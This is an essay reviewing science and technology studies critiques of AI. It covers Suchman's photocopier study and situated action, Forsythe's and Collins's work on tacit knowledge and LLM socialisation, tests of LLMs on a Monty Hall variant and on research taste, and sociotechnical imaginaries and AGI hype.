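# The science and technology studies critique of artificial intelligence

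## What is science and technology studies, and why did Lucy Suchman say AI had misunderstood human action?

Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people produce scientific knowledge and technologies, and how science, technology and society shape one another. It took form in the 1970s, when sociologists and anthropologists began to observe laboratories and engineering offices much as earlier anthropologists had observed villages. Their typical method is ethnography, the long observation of a group at work, often while joining in the work. The French researcher Bruno Latour, for instance, spent almost two years in a California laboratory watching biochemists turn instrument readings into published facts.

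Much of the field follows the symmetry principle, which the sociologist David Bloor set out in 1976. Under this principle, researchers should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. A historian who explains a failed theory by its author's training and loyalties must also look for such causes behind a successful theory, and can't just say that it succeeded because it was true. The principle is a rule of method, so a researcher can follow it without holding that all theories are equally good.

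In the 1980s, when STS researchers first took an interest in AI, the term mostly meant programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. The best-known commercial product was the expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from interviews with human experts. Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who did fieldwork among the builders of expert systems, and Harry Collins, a sociologist of tacit knowledge, also criticized these systems. Many AI researchers worked from the planning model, the view that intelligent action consists of forming a plan and carrying it out. An example is STRIPS, a program that controlled a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Its programmers described each action the robot could take by its preconditions and effects. Given a goal, STRIPS looked for actions that would produce it, took the preconditions of those actions as new goals, and worked backwards until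 it reached the robot's present situation.

The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram argued in 1960 that plans control what a living creature does much as a program controls a computer. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman set out to show that this was wrong by studying how people used a photocopier.

### The photocopier study

Suchman came to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) as a doctoral student in 1979. Xerox had launched a large photocopier with an advertisement promising that users only had to press a green button, and customers were complaining that the machine was "too complicated". Suchman recalls in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) that she persuaded her colleagues to install one at PARC and filmed co-workers trying to use it. These scientists and engineers struggled too. She concluded that people had trouble because this particular machine was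 unfamiliar, and that new users would have to work to make sense of it however much the instructions improved.

Her colleagues tried a different remedy, an "expert help system" that would coach the user from a screen attached to the copier. In *On rereading*, Duguid (2013) sums up the idea as building a machine that understood the user if the user could not understand the machine. Richard Fikes, who designed the help system, was also one of the two creators of STRIPS, so he brought the planning model to the copier more or less directly.

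The system first asked the user about the originals and the copies she wanted. Her answers selected a plan, which the screen showed her one instruction at a time. Sensors detected a few physical changes, such as a cover closing or paper arriving in a tray. After each change, the program started from the last step of the plan and checked whether that step's preconditions held. If one did not, the program went back to the earlier step that would satisfy it and displayed that step's instruction. The design relied on the assumption that a user who was following the instructions must be carrying out the plan.

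For her thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), Suchman filmed people using this system for the first time. She chose copying jobs that had given new users trouble in real offices and then left her subjects alone with the machine. Some worked in pairs, which she encouraged because people working together tell each other what they think is going on. She doesn't report how many people took part or how many sessions she filmed, and she later called the study "a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry". It therefore gives no idea of how often the system failed, though it records the failures in detail.

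Suchman transcribed the films into a table of four columns. The first column recorded what the users did that the machine could not detect, including everything they said. The second recorded the few actions that the machine's sensors registered, the third what the machine displayed or did, and the fourth the designer's reason for that response. Only the two middle columns were available to both the user and the machine. The table below condenses one of her cases, in which two users wanted four copies of a loose three-page document.

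| What the users did, undetected | What the machine registered | What the machine did | The designer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed that the copier took one page at a time | Paper in the document feeder | Displayed the instruction to press Start | The document is loaded |
| Looked for the Start button and found it on the screen | Start selected | Made four copies, then displayed the instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete |
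| Asked aloud whether it had made four copies of the first page, and took that page out | Feeder empty | Displayed the instruction to remove the copies | The originals are out |
| Asked whether it was time to put in page two, and put it in | Paper in the feeder | Displayed the instruction to remove the originals again | Originals are still in the feeder |

The users made their mistake at the start, when they loaded only one of the three originals. An earlier screen had displayed an instruction to load them all together, but nothing in the film suggests that the users consulted it, probably because they believed they already knew how to copy a page. The program moved on whether the feeder held one page or three, and the users took the new instruction as a sign that they had done the right thing. When one of them asked about "four of the first", anyone who knew the copier would have caught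 the error, but the screen displayed a message that the copies had been made, which was true on either understanding of the job. By the last row, both sides were stuck because the users had replaced page one with page two and were waiting for the copier to go on, while the program could not finish until the feeder was empty.

Suchman calls this a garden path, because the error goes unnoticed when it happens and is hard to trace afterwards. In another case, the users had to slide a small cover over a book on the glass, but they closed the whole lid above it instead. The sensors registered a closed lid, so the screen returned to the instruction for opening it. The users took this for the next step and ended up repeating the same steps. They were relying on habits from conversation, where a repeated request means that one should do the thing again or do it better, never that one has just undone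 an earlier step.

The same design could also work very well. When one pair of users repeated a job at a reduced size, the program skipped the steps whose results were still in place, and the users noticed nothing remarkable. The program had no record of what they had done before and only tied certain states of the machine to certain instructions. Suchman describes this indifference to circumstances as both "a central design resource, and a fundamental limitation".

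People also supply much of the meaning they find in a machine's replies. Suchman recounts an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room, who answered at random. The students found sensible advice in the answers. When two answers conflicted, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more or had some deeper purpose. Suchman used the result to explain the success of ELIZA, a simple conversation program of the 1960s. The result also means that a smooth exchange with a machine is weak evidence that the machine has understood anything.

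### What Suchman claimed about plans

Suchman went beyond criticizing the help system to make a larger claim about people. She argued that people work out all purposeful action in response to the circumstances in which it takes place, and she called this situated action. On her account, plans are resources that people use when they think about action. They make plans beforehand to prepare themselves, and afterwards they describe what they did as if it had followed a plan. She wrote that plans "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it".

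Suchman's opening example comes from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with only a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman's point was that the European, too, has to deal with the sea as he finds it, and that his chart hides this.

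In her 1987 book, which grew out of the thesis, Suchman added the example of a canoe. Someone about to run a set of rapids may well plan a route from above, but once in the current, she wrote, "you effectively abandon the plan and fall back on whatever skills are available". In a sentence reproduced in *lessons from lucy suchman*, an online collection of her remarks, she described the plan's purpose as orienting the canoeist beforehand. In the thesis, she made the same point with a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be able to see it.

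Suchman noted that social studies of science advise researchers to ask how scientists produce a theory and to leave aside whether it is valid. She knowingly departed from this advice by asking whether the planning model was valid. She wrote that there was a reality of human action, which both she and the cognitive scientists were trying to describe faithfully. Her claim is therefore open to the same sort of test as theirs.

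The copier study is good evidence for the modest claim that no set of instructions spells out the actions needed to follow it. The users constantly had to work out which part was the "document cover" or what counted as finished. But Suchman also denied that plans are the mechanism that generates action, and the evidence for that seems thinner. The user with page two in her hand acted ahead of any instruction because she already had a definite idea of the procedure, and Suchman herself says that the strength of this idea supplied the next step. That idea looks a lot like a plan, even if it was the wrong one. It left plenty open, such as exactly when to put the page in, but it still helped determine what she did.

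### The reply from symbolic AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and his Carnegie Mellon colleague Alonso Vera disputed the strongest example for the claim, the canoe. Vera and Simon (1993) argued in *Situated Action* that the example was badly wrong about canoeing, because a person likely to have to abandon the plan in the middle of the rapids would be foolish to set out. They observed that stunt performers say 99 per cent of the work is in the planning, and that the planning keeps them from getting hurt.

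They objected mainly that Suchman had treated plans as fixed lists of actions. Most plans, they argued, are "strategies that determine each successive action as a function of current information". A good plan for the rapids includes ways of recovering when the canoe drifts off its line. On this view, responding to circumstances is part of carrying out a plan.

They then argued that situated action is itself symbolic. They defined a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that stands for something, whether or not anyone is conscious of it. On their account, a driver who rounds a bend without thinking still turns the light on her retina into a symbol for "road curves left", which triggers another symbol that starts her arms moving. Practice, they thought, makes her unaware of these steps, but the steps still happen in her head. As evidence, they cited 35 years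 of programs that simulated human thinking, and robots that coped with changing surroundings.

The objection about strategies is strong, but it does not fully answer Suchman's problem. A rule such as "if you drift left, paddle right" helps only a canoeist who can tell, in this water, that she is drifting. The 1985 thesis had already made a similar point, that describing an action as consistent with a plan does not explain how the person fitted the plan to the situation. Vera and Simon answered that perception does the fitting and is itself computation, although they granted that AI had simulated it only with great difficulty. In 1993 neither side had a machine that could settle the disagreement.

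Suchman answered in the same issue of the journal, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993), and drew on that exchange for the opening chapter of her 2007 edition. There she writes that the problem she thinks has lasted is that prescriptions for action "presuppose contingent forms of action that they cannot fully specify". This claim is easier to defend than the canoe example because it is consistent with plans having effects. It means only that something besides the plan has to carry it out.

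William Clancey, a researcher on expert systems, defended the situated view on different grounds. In *Situated Action*, his own reply to Vera and Simon, Clancey (1993) denied that anyone was rejecting plans or symbolic models. He argued that Vera and Simon had mistaken a description of behaviour for the mechanism behind it, as if a falling object accelerated in order to obey Newton's law. He also thought their definition of a symbol was too broad, and asked what it could explain if it covered vending machines, cats and people alike. Clancey expected a better account to come from studying the brain, where perception and movement arise together, and he said that the programs of the day could not go beyond the categories their programmers had stored in them.

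The 2007 edition reprints Suchman's original chapters almost unchanged, with new footnotes, because she believed the argument held equally well twenty years on. But her question had changed. Influenced by feminist studies of science, she now asked how and when people draw the line between humans and machines, and with what consequences, rather than whether the two are alike. She later extended this interest to the term "AI" itself in a 2023 essay. No improvement in machines could refute an answer to the newer question, but the older claim, which she kept, is more open to refutation by better machines.

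### What today's agents show

AI agents now provide the sort of test that was missing in 1993. An agent is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, that works in a loop with software tools. It writes a plan, runs a command, reads the result and revises the plan. This closely matches Vera and Simon's description of a plan. Agents do long and unfamiliar jobs this way, so a computer can combine planning with continual adjustment to circumstances. The written plan also affects what the agent does, because each step depends on the text in the agent's input, and changing the plan in that text is likely to change the next step. If Suchman's thesis means that plans play no part in producing action, agents are a counterexample, at least for machines.

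Language model agents offer little support for the symbolic programs that Vera and Simon were defending. Nobody wrote the rules by which a language model recognises that a test has failed or that a user is annoyed. The network acquired these abilities in training, so Clancey was right that progress would require moving beyond categories stored by programmers. His belief that perception and bodily movement must develop together looks weaker, given how much these models learned from text. Vera and Simon's definition of a symbol may be broad enough to cover the inside of a neural network, but then Clancey could ask again what the definition explains. An agent's success also doesn't reveal how people act, because people may do the same job in a different way.

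A modern assistant would probably have rescued the two copier users. The help system could not detect their talk, but a language model could take it in, and a question about "four of the first" would be enough to reveal the misunderstanding. Machines now miss less, but an agent still has only the messages, files and screens that someone has connected to it, and it lacks whatever its user saw no need to mention. When a command reports success in a way that fits two different ideas of the job, as the copier's message did, the agent and its user can still continue for a long time without noticing the misunderstanding.

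## Can a machine acquire knowledge that experts share but do not write down?

The photocopier's help system could not detect what its users took for granted. The builders of expert systems had a similar difficulty, since doctors and chemists also take a lot for granted. To try to overcome it, a "knowledge engineer", usually a graduate student, interviewed an expert and slowly turned the answers into rules.

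Diana Forsythe and Bruce Buchanan, who built such programs himself, studied these engineers at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory. In *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (1989), they described pitfalls they had observed in the interviews. Some came from how the engineers asked questions, and others from what the engineers thought knowledge was.

Roy explains in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay on Forsythe's findings, that the engineers saw nothing puzzling about knowledge. They believed that experts, unlike novices, had it in their heads as rules that they could state and that would hold anywhere. The engineers therefore mostly interviewed one person and treated the answers as the knowledge of a whole field. An anthropologist would also have watched the expert at work, to compare what people do with what they think they do.

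The engineers described their own jobs just as selectively. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe reported that they used the word "work" mainly for designing and programming systems, and left out much else they did, such as meetings and correspondence. She connected this habit with the interviews, since someone who doesn't count talking to colleagues as part of their own work is unlikely to ask a doctor about it.

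The finished programs did well on problems their rules covered but would, in the builders' phrase, "fall off the knowledge cliff" on others. A program with rules for bacterial infections, for example, may have no rule for recognising that a patient has a different kind of illness. The builders regarded this as a purely technical problem, while Forsythe thought the builders' unexamined assumptions had helped to cause it. Her fieldwork is good evidence that they left things out, but it can't really distinguish between the two explanations, because a program made of fixed rules would probably be brittle even if an anthropologist had done the interviewing.

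James Fleck challenged Forsythe's account in *Knowing Engineers?*, and she replied in "STS (Re)constructs Anthropology", which extended the dispute to her own discipline. Roy objects that the engineers she studied were not typical of AI. Other AI researchers wrote openly that any formal representation of knowledge is a stand-in for the real thing and must leave something out. Roy suspects that the engineers held a narrow idea of knowledge because their tools accepted only rules. This correction seems fair, and it shifts some of the blame from the engineers' culture to the format they had to work in. Engdahl (2025) found in *Pixels and Weights* that today's computer-vision laboratories also depend on less visible work, as researchers interpret opaque models together and coordinate the creation of datasets to test them.

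### Collins on tacit knowledge

Much of what the engineers missed was tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words. Harry Collins argues that a machine's chances of acquiring it depend on why nobody has written it down. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he calls it relational when it is unwritten because of how people happen to deal with one another. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realise that a colleague lacks it.

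Somatic tacit knowledge comes from having a human body. Few cyclists can explain how they keep their balance, but engineers can work out the mechanics and build a machine that balances. Collective tacit knowledge, which Collins regards as the real obstacle for AI, belongs to a social group. To ride the same bicycle through traffic, a cyclist has to know what drivers and pedestrians in that city expect of each other, and Collins holds that people learn this only by living among them.

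His main example of relational tacit knowledge is the TEA-laser, a type of gas laser that many physicists tried to build from circuit diagrams. The diagram showed a capacitor joined by a lead to the laser's upper electrode. Since the capacitor was about the size of a car battery, a newcomer would naturally stand it on the bench, and then the laser would not work. Physicists in a group with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the lead short, which lowered its inductance, so it held back a sudden pulse of current less. People could copy the arrangement without knowing why it mattered. Physicists only later explained it in terms of inductance and wrote it down.

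A language model trained after the advice was written down could pass it on. But researchers keep inventing new tricks and share them in conversation first, so a machine that only reads will lag behind the newest part of any science. The laser example supports only the claim that such a machine learns late, not that it can never learn what a group knows.

### Why reading is not socialisation

Collins bases the stronger claim on socialisation, which means learning a group's language, skills and standards by taking part in its life. Collins (2024) describes the stages of this process in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*. Small children learn to speak and pick up basic moral ideas at home. At school they learn to write and meet their first technical concepts, and they later join a specialist group through a university or an apprenticeship. A large language model (LLM)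 starts partway through the school stage, with written text, and has no early childhood to build on.

Collins thinks early childhood matters because a family restricts what a child hears. Parents call a rattle a rattle every time, and he speculates that the child gets her first idea of truth from this consistency. Like families, research groups are small, meet face to face and are careful about admitting strangers, but the internet has no such boundary. Collins imagines a baby who can miraculously read and is given the whole internet without guidance. She would be conscious but would form no stable picture of the world, so he concludes that his argument holds whether or not a machine is conscious.

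Collins illustrated the problem by asking ChatGPT who he was. It listed six books as his. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, another didn't seem to exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people. Developers try to correct such behaviour by having people rank a model's answers and training it on the rankings, which Collins regards as socialising the machine after the event.

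An anonymous referee objected that a newer ChatGPT no longer made these mistakes about his books. Collins answered that developers could get the same improvement by adding a program that checked titles against a list, and that he wanted to know how the newer version had improved. The request is reasonable, but it makes his view hard for outsiders to test, because companies seldom publish such details and better answers alone won't satisfy him.

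Collins nevertheless thinks neural networks come nearer to socialisation than any earlier AI, because they learn from language as people actually use it and could in principle keep up as it changes. He has long argued that a person can learn to talk like an expert through immersion in the experts' conversation, without practising their craft. He did this himself during 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, and twice passed tests in which he had to answer questions as one of them would. By this argument, a machine doesn't need a working body to become fluent in a specialism. He suggests that a machine able to follow speech and recognise objects might one day grow up in something like a family. He objects to how LLMs learn at present, and better machines could in principle overcome that objection.

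### Physicists and a fringe paper

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply the argument to research. They start from a 2014 study in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor. The paper attacked the standard detectors, in which light travels through a vacuum. One physicist called it professionally done, but they all chose not to study it further. Collins drew up a list of eight grounds for ignoring it:

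1. Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. Something about the style put them off, though they could not say exactly what.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had not come across this article, or a similar one by him.
6. He had achieved little as a scientist.
7. The journal and the paper relied on a small circle of authors who cited one another.
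8. It was a typical crank attack on relativity, and such attacks were out of date.

Collins added the first ground from his own understanding of how science works, and the physicists supplied the rest. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make these judgements almost entirely by talking to one another in small groups, and that LLMs have no access to these conversations.

Several of the grounds do leave traces in writing, however. Citation records show whether a journal is obscure and whether its authors mostly cite each other, and the author's own record is public. Collins and Thorne accept that an LLM might arrive at similar criteria from written sources. They object that a purely statistical filter would throw out every radical idea, whereas physicists will give some strange claims a brief hearing. Joe Weber had earned his colleagues' respect, so they gave him a hearing when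 he claimed that his detectors were orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone had believed. But a physicist who drops a paper because he has never heard of its author is also using a crude filter, and one respondent admitted the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". Collins and Thorne don't report giving the paper to an LLM, so the study doesn't measure how much a machine's verdict would have differed.

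### The goat and the apocalypse

They did run a direct comparison using a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original puzzle, one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat and offers a switch to box B. The contestant should accept, because A still has a 1/3 chance of holding the car, which leaves 2/3 for B.

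In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could have seen the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne suspect that the models had picked up online discussion of Fraser's example, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand. To test this with a variant that nobody had discussed, they asked 20 LLMs in late April 2025 whether the contestant should switch when survivors of an apocalypse play the same game.

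All 20 said yes. A few mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car without petrol. Anyone who wants the goat should stay with A, contrary to the usual advice, because staying wins a goat with probability 2/3 and switching to B wins one with probability 1/3. If the rules allow it, taking the open box C guarantees a goat.

Fourteen people answered the same question. Collins and Thorne dropped two replies that gave no explanation and two from people who got caught up in disputing the original solution. All ten remaining respondents considered that a goat might now be worth more, and one person asked for box C. Some got the odds wrong, including two who put the chances at 50:50. The people were therefore better than the machines at seeing what the question might be about, but worse at the arithmetic.

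The sample is small, and it is less varied than it looks because six of the 20 LLMs were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Gemini. Even if all four dropped replies count as failures, ten of the 14 people saw the point, and none of the LLMs did. A more serious weakness is that Collins and Thorne explained the ordinary puzzle and its solution to the people beforehand but gave the LLMs only the new version. Someone who has just heard the ordinary version is likely to notice what has changed and to suppose that it changed for a reason. On its own, the new version looks a lot like a textbook exercise with some irrelevant details added.

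Collins and Thorne's explanation of the result is also too hard to refute. They expected LLMs to handle the question within a year or two, because their own article would make the answer public or because developers would add it by hand. Both failure and later success would therefore support their explanation. They grant that better designs and training can improve LLMs, yet they conclude that LLMs seem cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer".

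One of their own trials counts against that conclusion. After ChatGPT had learned to deal with glass doors, Collins went back to ordinary doors but had the goats leave droppings as they walked to their places. ChatGPT got this right too, although it is hard to believe anyone had discussed such a case online. Collins and Thorne call this a puzzle. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned something more general than the answer to Fraser's question. The LLMs of April 2025 are now out of date and the apocalypse question is public, so a fair test of current models would need variants that their developers have not seen.

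### Can a machine make a discovery?

Collins and Thorne accept that LLMs match doctoral students at searching the literature, but not at "original thought". STS researchers had a similar argument in 1989, when the philosopher Peter Slezak claimed that BACON, a family of programs by Herbert Simon and his colleagues, had already made scientific discoveries. As Alai explains in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, the simplest version looked for constants in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried their product.

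These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law from each planet's distance from the sun, *D*, and the time it takes to complete an orbit, *P*. Distance and time rise together, so the program calculates *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. That rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies again and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet.

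Slezak thought that BACON's results were free of social influence and that they refuted the Strong Programme, Bloor's project of explaining scientific beliefs, including true ones, by social causes. According to Engdahl, Collins replied that the program simply contained the collective knowledge of the people who had instructed it, and the sociologist Augustine Brannigan added that people had set the program up and had to decide whether its output was a discovery. Alai reports a simpler objection from the philosopher Donald Gillies, that BACON found only laws that scientists already knew.

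Gillies's objection does not apply to recent results. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions of theoretical computer science. The first was that the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero must grow essentially as the square of the list's size. The second was that the time needed to find the shortest route between every two points in a network must grow essentially as the cube of the network's size. The new algorithms lower the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. These reductions are tiny, but the assumptions had ruled out any reduction in the exponents. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it, as Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up.

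This still doesn't rescue Slezak's argument, because the model learned from what generations of mathematicians had written. But mathematicians also learn from one another, so if learning from a community rules out original thought, they have none either. The proof also counts against the claim that LLMs improve only as people write more down, since the literature contained the assumption that the result was false and no proof to copy.

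Collins and Thorne could reply with their claim that machines can contribute to "hypernormal" sciences, in which researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They give molecular biology as an example, and say that such work is limited only by time and resources and requires neither creativity nor persuading colleagues. Theoretical computer scientists do share a standard for what counts as a proof, but their field fits the description less well on creativity, since the model found methods that the field had assumed could not exist. Collins and Thorne also write that any field in which computers contribute knowledge "must be close to being hypernormal". Unless they can say in advance which fields qualify, no machine discovery could count against their claim.

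A more defensible version of their view is that machines do best where someone can check the answer, and worse where experts have to judge what is worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested this judgement with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. With so few pairs, luck could easily move a score by five points, but the gap is larger. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

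These results are the best recent evidence for Collins's view, particularly because newer models did no better. But a model might also choose badly because its training rewarded the wrong things, so the results don't establish that the models lack collective tacit knowledge. One test would be to give a model the written proposals and recordings of the experts' discussions, and see whether its choices moved closer to theirs.

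## How do predictions about AGI gain authority, and does calling them hype refute them?

Companies and governments base their AI spending largely on what they expect future machines to do. Many of these expectations concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. STS researchers have asked why people believe predictions about AGI and who gains when they do. Their main concept comes from a study of nuclear power by Sheila Jasanoff, who teaches STS at Harvard, and Sang-Hyun Kim.

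### Nuclear power and national visions

In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim (2009) compared how the United States and South Korea developed and regulated nuclear power. The American government presented itself as a responsible regulator that could contain a potentially runaway technology. The South Korean government pursued "atoms for development" and built this aim into its scientific and political practices. The two countries later responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and Jasanoff and Kim traced this to the different futures each had imagined for itself.

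In 2009 Jasanoff and Kim defined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that a nation expresses in its scientific and technological projects. In 2015 Jasanoff redefined them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which people expect science and technology to make attainable. The new definition covers companies and other organised groups as well as nations. Richter (2026), in *Negotiating the future of AI*, explains that an imaginary is more than a story because powerful organisations commit resources to it. But Richter also finds that the concept is vague in practice and that researchers identify imaginaries in very different ways.

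The nuclear comparison makes it hard to believe that the technology alone determined each country's policy. It is weaker evidence that the imaginaries determined it, since the countries also differed in wealth and form of government.

A case from cloning research shows how strong an imaginary can be. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a research proposal by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, discusses Hwang Woo-Suk, a celebrated South Korean scientist who fabricated results on stem cells from cloned human embryos. After the fraud came out, nearly 70 per cent of South Koreans in one poll still wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the technology to clone embryos. Jasanoff and her colleagues attribute this support to the hope that Korean technology would secure the nation's economic future. That hope may well explain the loyalty to Hwang, but it took an investigation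 of his research to establish that the results were false.

Jasanoff seems to have said little about AI. *Media*, her own selection of interviews and lectures, lists only one title that mentions it, a keynote from 2023. She said more in a podcast, the Harvard Gazette's *‘Harvard Thinking’: Is AI friend or foe?* (2024), where she complained that people describe the promises of AI in detail but its threats only vaguely, and recalled similar hype about nanotechnology. She wanted to know who would supply the venture capital and "whose anticipatory ideas get picked up and promoted". She also advised listeners to ask who would benefit from the promises and who might lose. These questions are about power and money, and she did not claim that the answers would show whether a forecast was right.

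### How a promise can help itself come true

Other researchers, in the sociology of expectations, study how particular promises affect what people do in the present. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) summarises their view that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, recounts that OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that language models improved as they grew larger. This gave investors a reason to think more money would buy better models, and ChatGPT's success strengthened it. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025. A company with that much money can buy more chips and hire more researchers, and if its next model is better, its next promise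 is easier to believe. McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024), in *(Un)stable diffusions*, think the big AI firms probably could not have afforded to train their models without attention and hype.

Vague promises may last longest. Belsunces Gonçalves cites earlier research which found that a technology with many possible uses recovers more easily from disappointment, because its promoters can change what they say it is for. A new kind of insulin has one use, so its promoters cannot do this.

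This research gives critics a reason to be cautious about dismissing predictions as hype. If hype attracts funding for the work that makes a technology succeed, a promise can serve the interests of the people who make it and also come true. Funding cannot make an impossible goal achievable, but nobody can tell from the size of an investment whether its goal is impossible.

### Two essays by chief executives

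Barkett's own study covers two essays from 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Intelligence Age*, which is about 1,000 words long, in September. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long, in October. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how wording and omissions support the writer's position. The essays differ a lot in style, but Barkett found the same four "rhetorical operations" in both.

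| Operation | What Altman wrote | What Amodei wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption: disclaiming the role of prophet, then taking it up | Granted that the story would not be entirely positive, then turned at once to the "tremendous" upside | Criticised AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicted a doubled human lifespan and the end of most cancer |
| Teleological naturalization: presenting AGI as the next stage of history | Traced a path from the Stone Age through the Industrial Age to the "Intelligence Age" | Described democracy as "where humanity was already headed", with AI as a way to get there sooner |
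| Qualified acknowledgment: admitting a problem, then setting it aside | Expected most jobs to change slowly, and added that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter | Listed five limits on what intelligence can achieve, then predicted 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years |
| Implicit indispensability: making the company seem necessary without discussing its business | Credited "we", meaning all of humanity, with working out how to make AI | Mentioned Anthropic only twice, and none of its competitors |

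Barkett argues that rivals have good reason to sound different, so the similarity probably comes partly from the position the two companies share, but accepts that imitation and market pressure may also have contributed. Two essays are too few to separate these explanations. Comparing them with optimistic essays by scientists who have no company to promote would help. If those scientists wrote in the same way, the similarity would come more from the kind of essay than from the companies' position.

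Barkett also reads some claims in the essays as stronger than they are. Barkett concludes that both men present AGI as inevitable, but the main passage Barkett quotes from Amodei is about democracy and includes the words "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett treats a caveat as genuine only if it narrows the claims that follow. Amodei's five limits seem to do this, because his main guess is that AI will speed up biology about tenfold, and he mentions a hundredfold only as a possibility. Barkett is right, though, that Amodei did not derive these numbers from any model.

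The study examines what the two men wrote but not how readers responded. It is therefore good evidence of how executives claim authority over the future, but it can't show how much authority people grant them.

### Are the promises too distant to check?

Most hype ends in disappointment when a product fails to do what its makers said. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI avoids this through "deep hype", the promise that it will transform civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check such a promise now, so investors can keep believing it. Belsunces Gonçalves supports the argument with public statements by AGI's promoters, but gives no rule for choosing them.

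The argument divides the uncertainty about AGI into nine areas. Four concern the technology: what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

Predictions about AGI are hard to check mainly because the term has no settled meaning, and a forecast that leaves it undefined is hard to prove wrong. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, classified definitions of AGI and found that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial definition, under which AI counts as AGI once it has generated at least $100 billion in profits. In 2023 two prominent researchers wrote that language models already were AGI, while others have argued that current methods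 can never produce it.

The dates are less of a problem than Belsunces Gonçalves suggests. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and 3,000 days from then is late 2032. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. Most people who read these forecasts when they came out will live to see whether they were right.

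Hedging can still protect a dated forecast from being proved wrong. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or might take much longer, so nothing that happens in 2026 can refute him. Legg's forecast of a 50 per cent chance also allows for either outcome, but researchers can test many such forecasts together by checking whether about half of the predicted events happened.

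Critics sometimes exaggerate the promises, too. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, AI firms constantly assert that AGI is "months or weeks away", but Legg, Altman and Hassabis all gave timelines of several years.

### How critics can add to the hype

In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, Lucy Suchman (2023) asks how people came to treat AI as a single thing, however much they disagree about it. Someone who argues that AI is dangerous and someone who argues that it is harmless both assume that it is one thing. Suchman thinks that this shared assumption encourages further investment, and that critics who don't question it help to maintain it. In a passage quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, she attributes the power of the term "AI" to a "strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters", since people who are unsure what it means suppose that others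 know.

Suchman doesn't deny that the techniques exist, but she wants critics to say which technique they mean, where people use it and with what effects. This is sound advice when comparing a program that scores loan applications with one that writes essays, because evidence about one is little help in judging the other. It works less well for large language models. A single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems, so a general name for it is more than promotion. Critics who avoided all general terms would find it hard to discuss whether machines are becoming more general.

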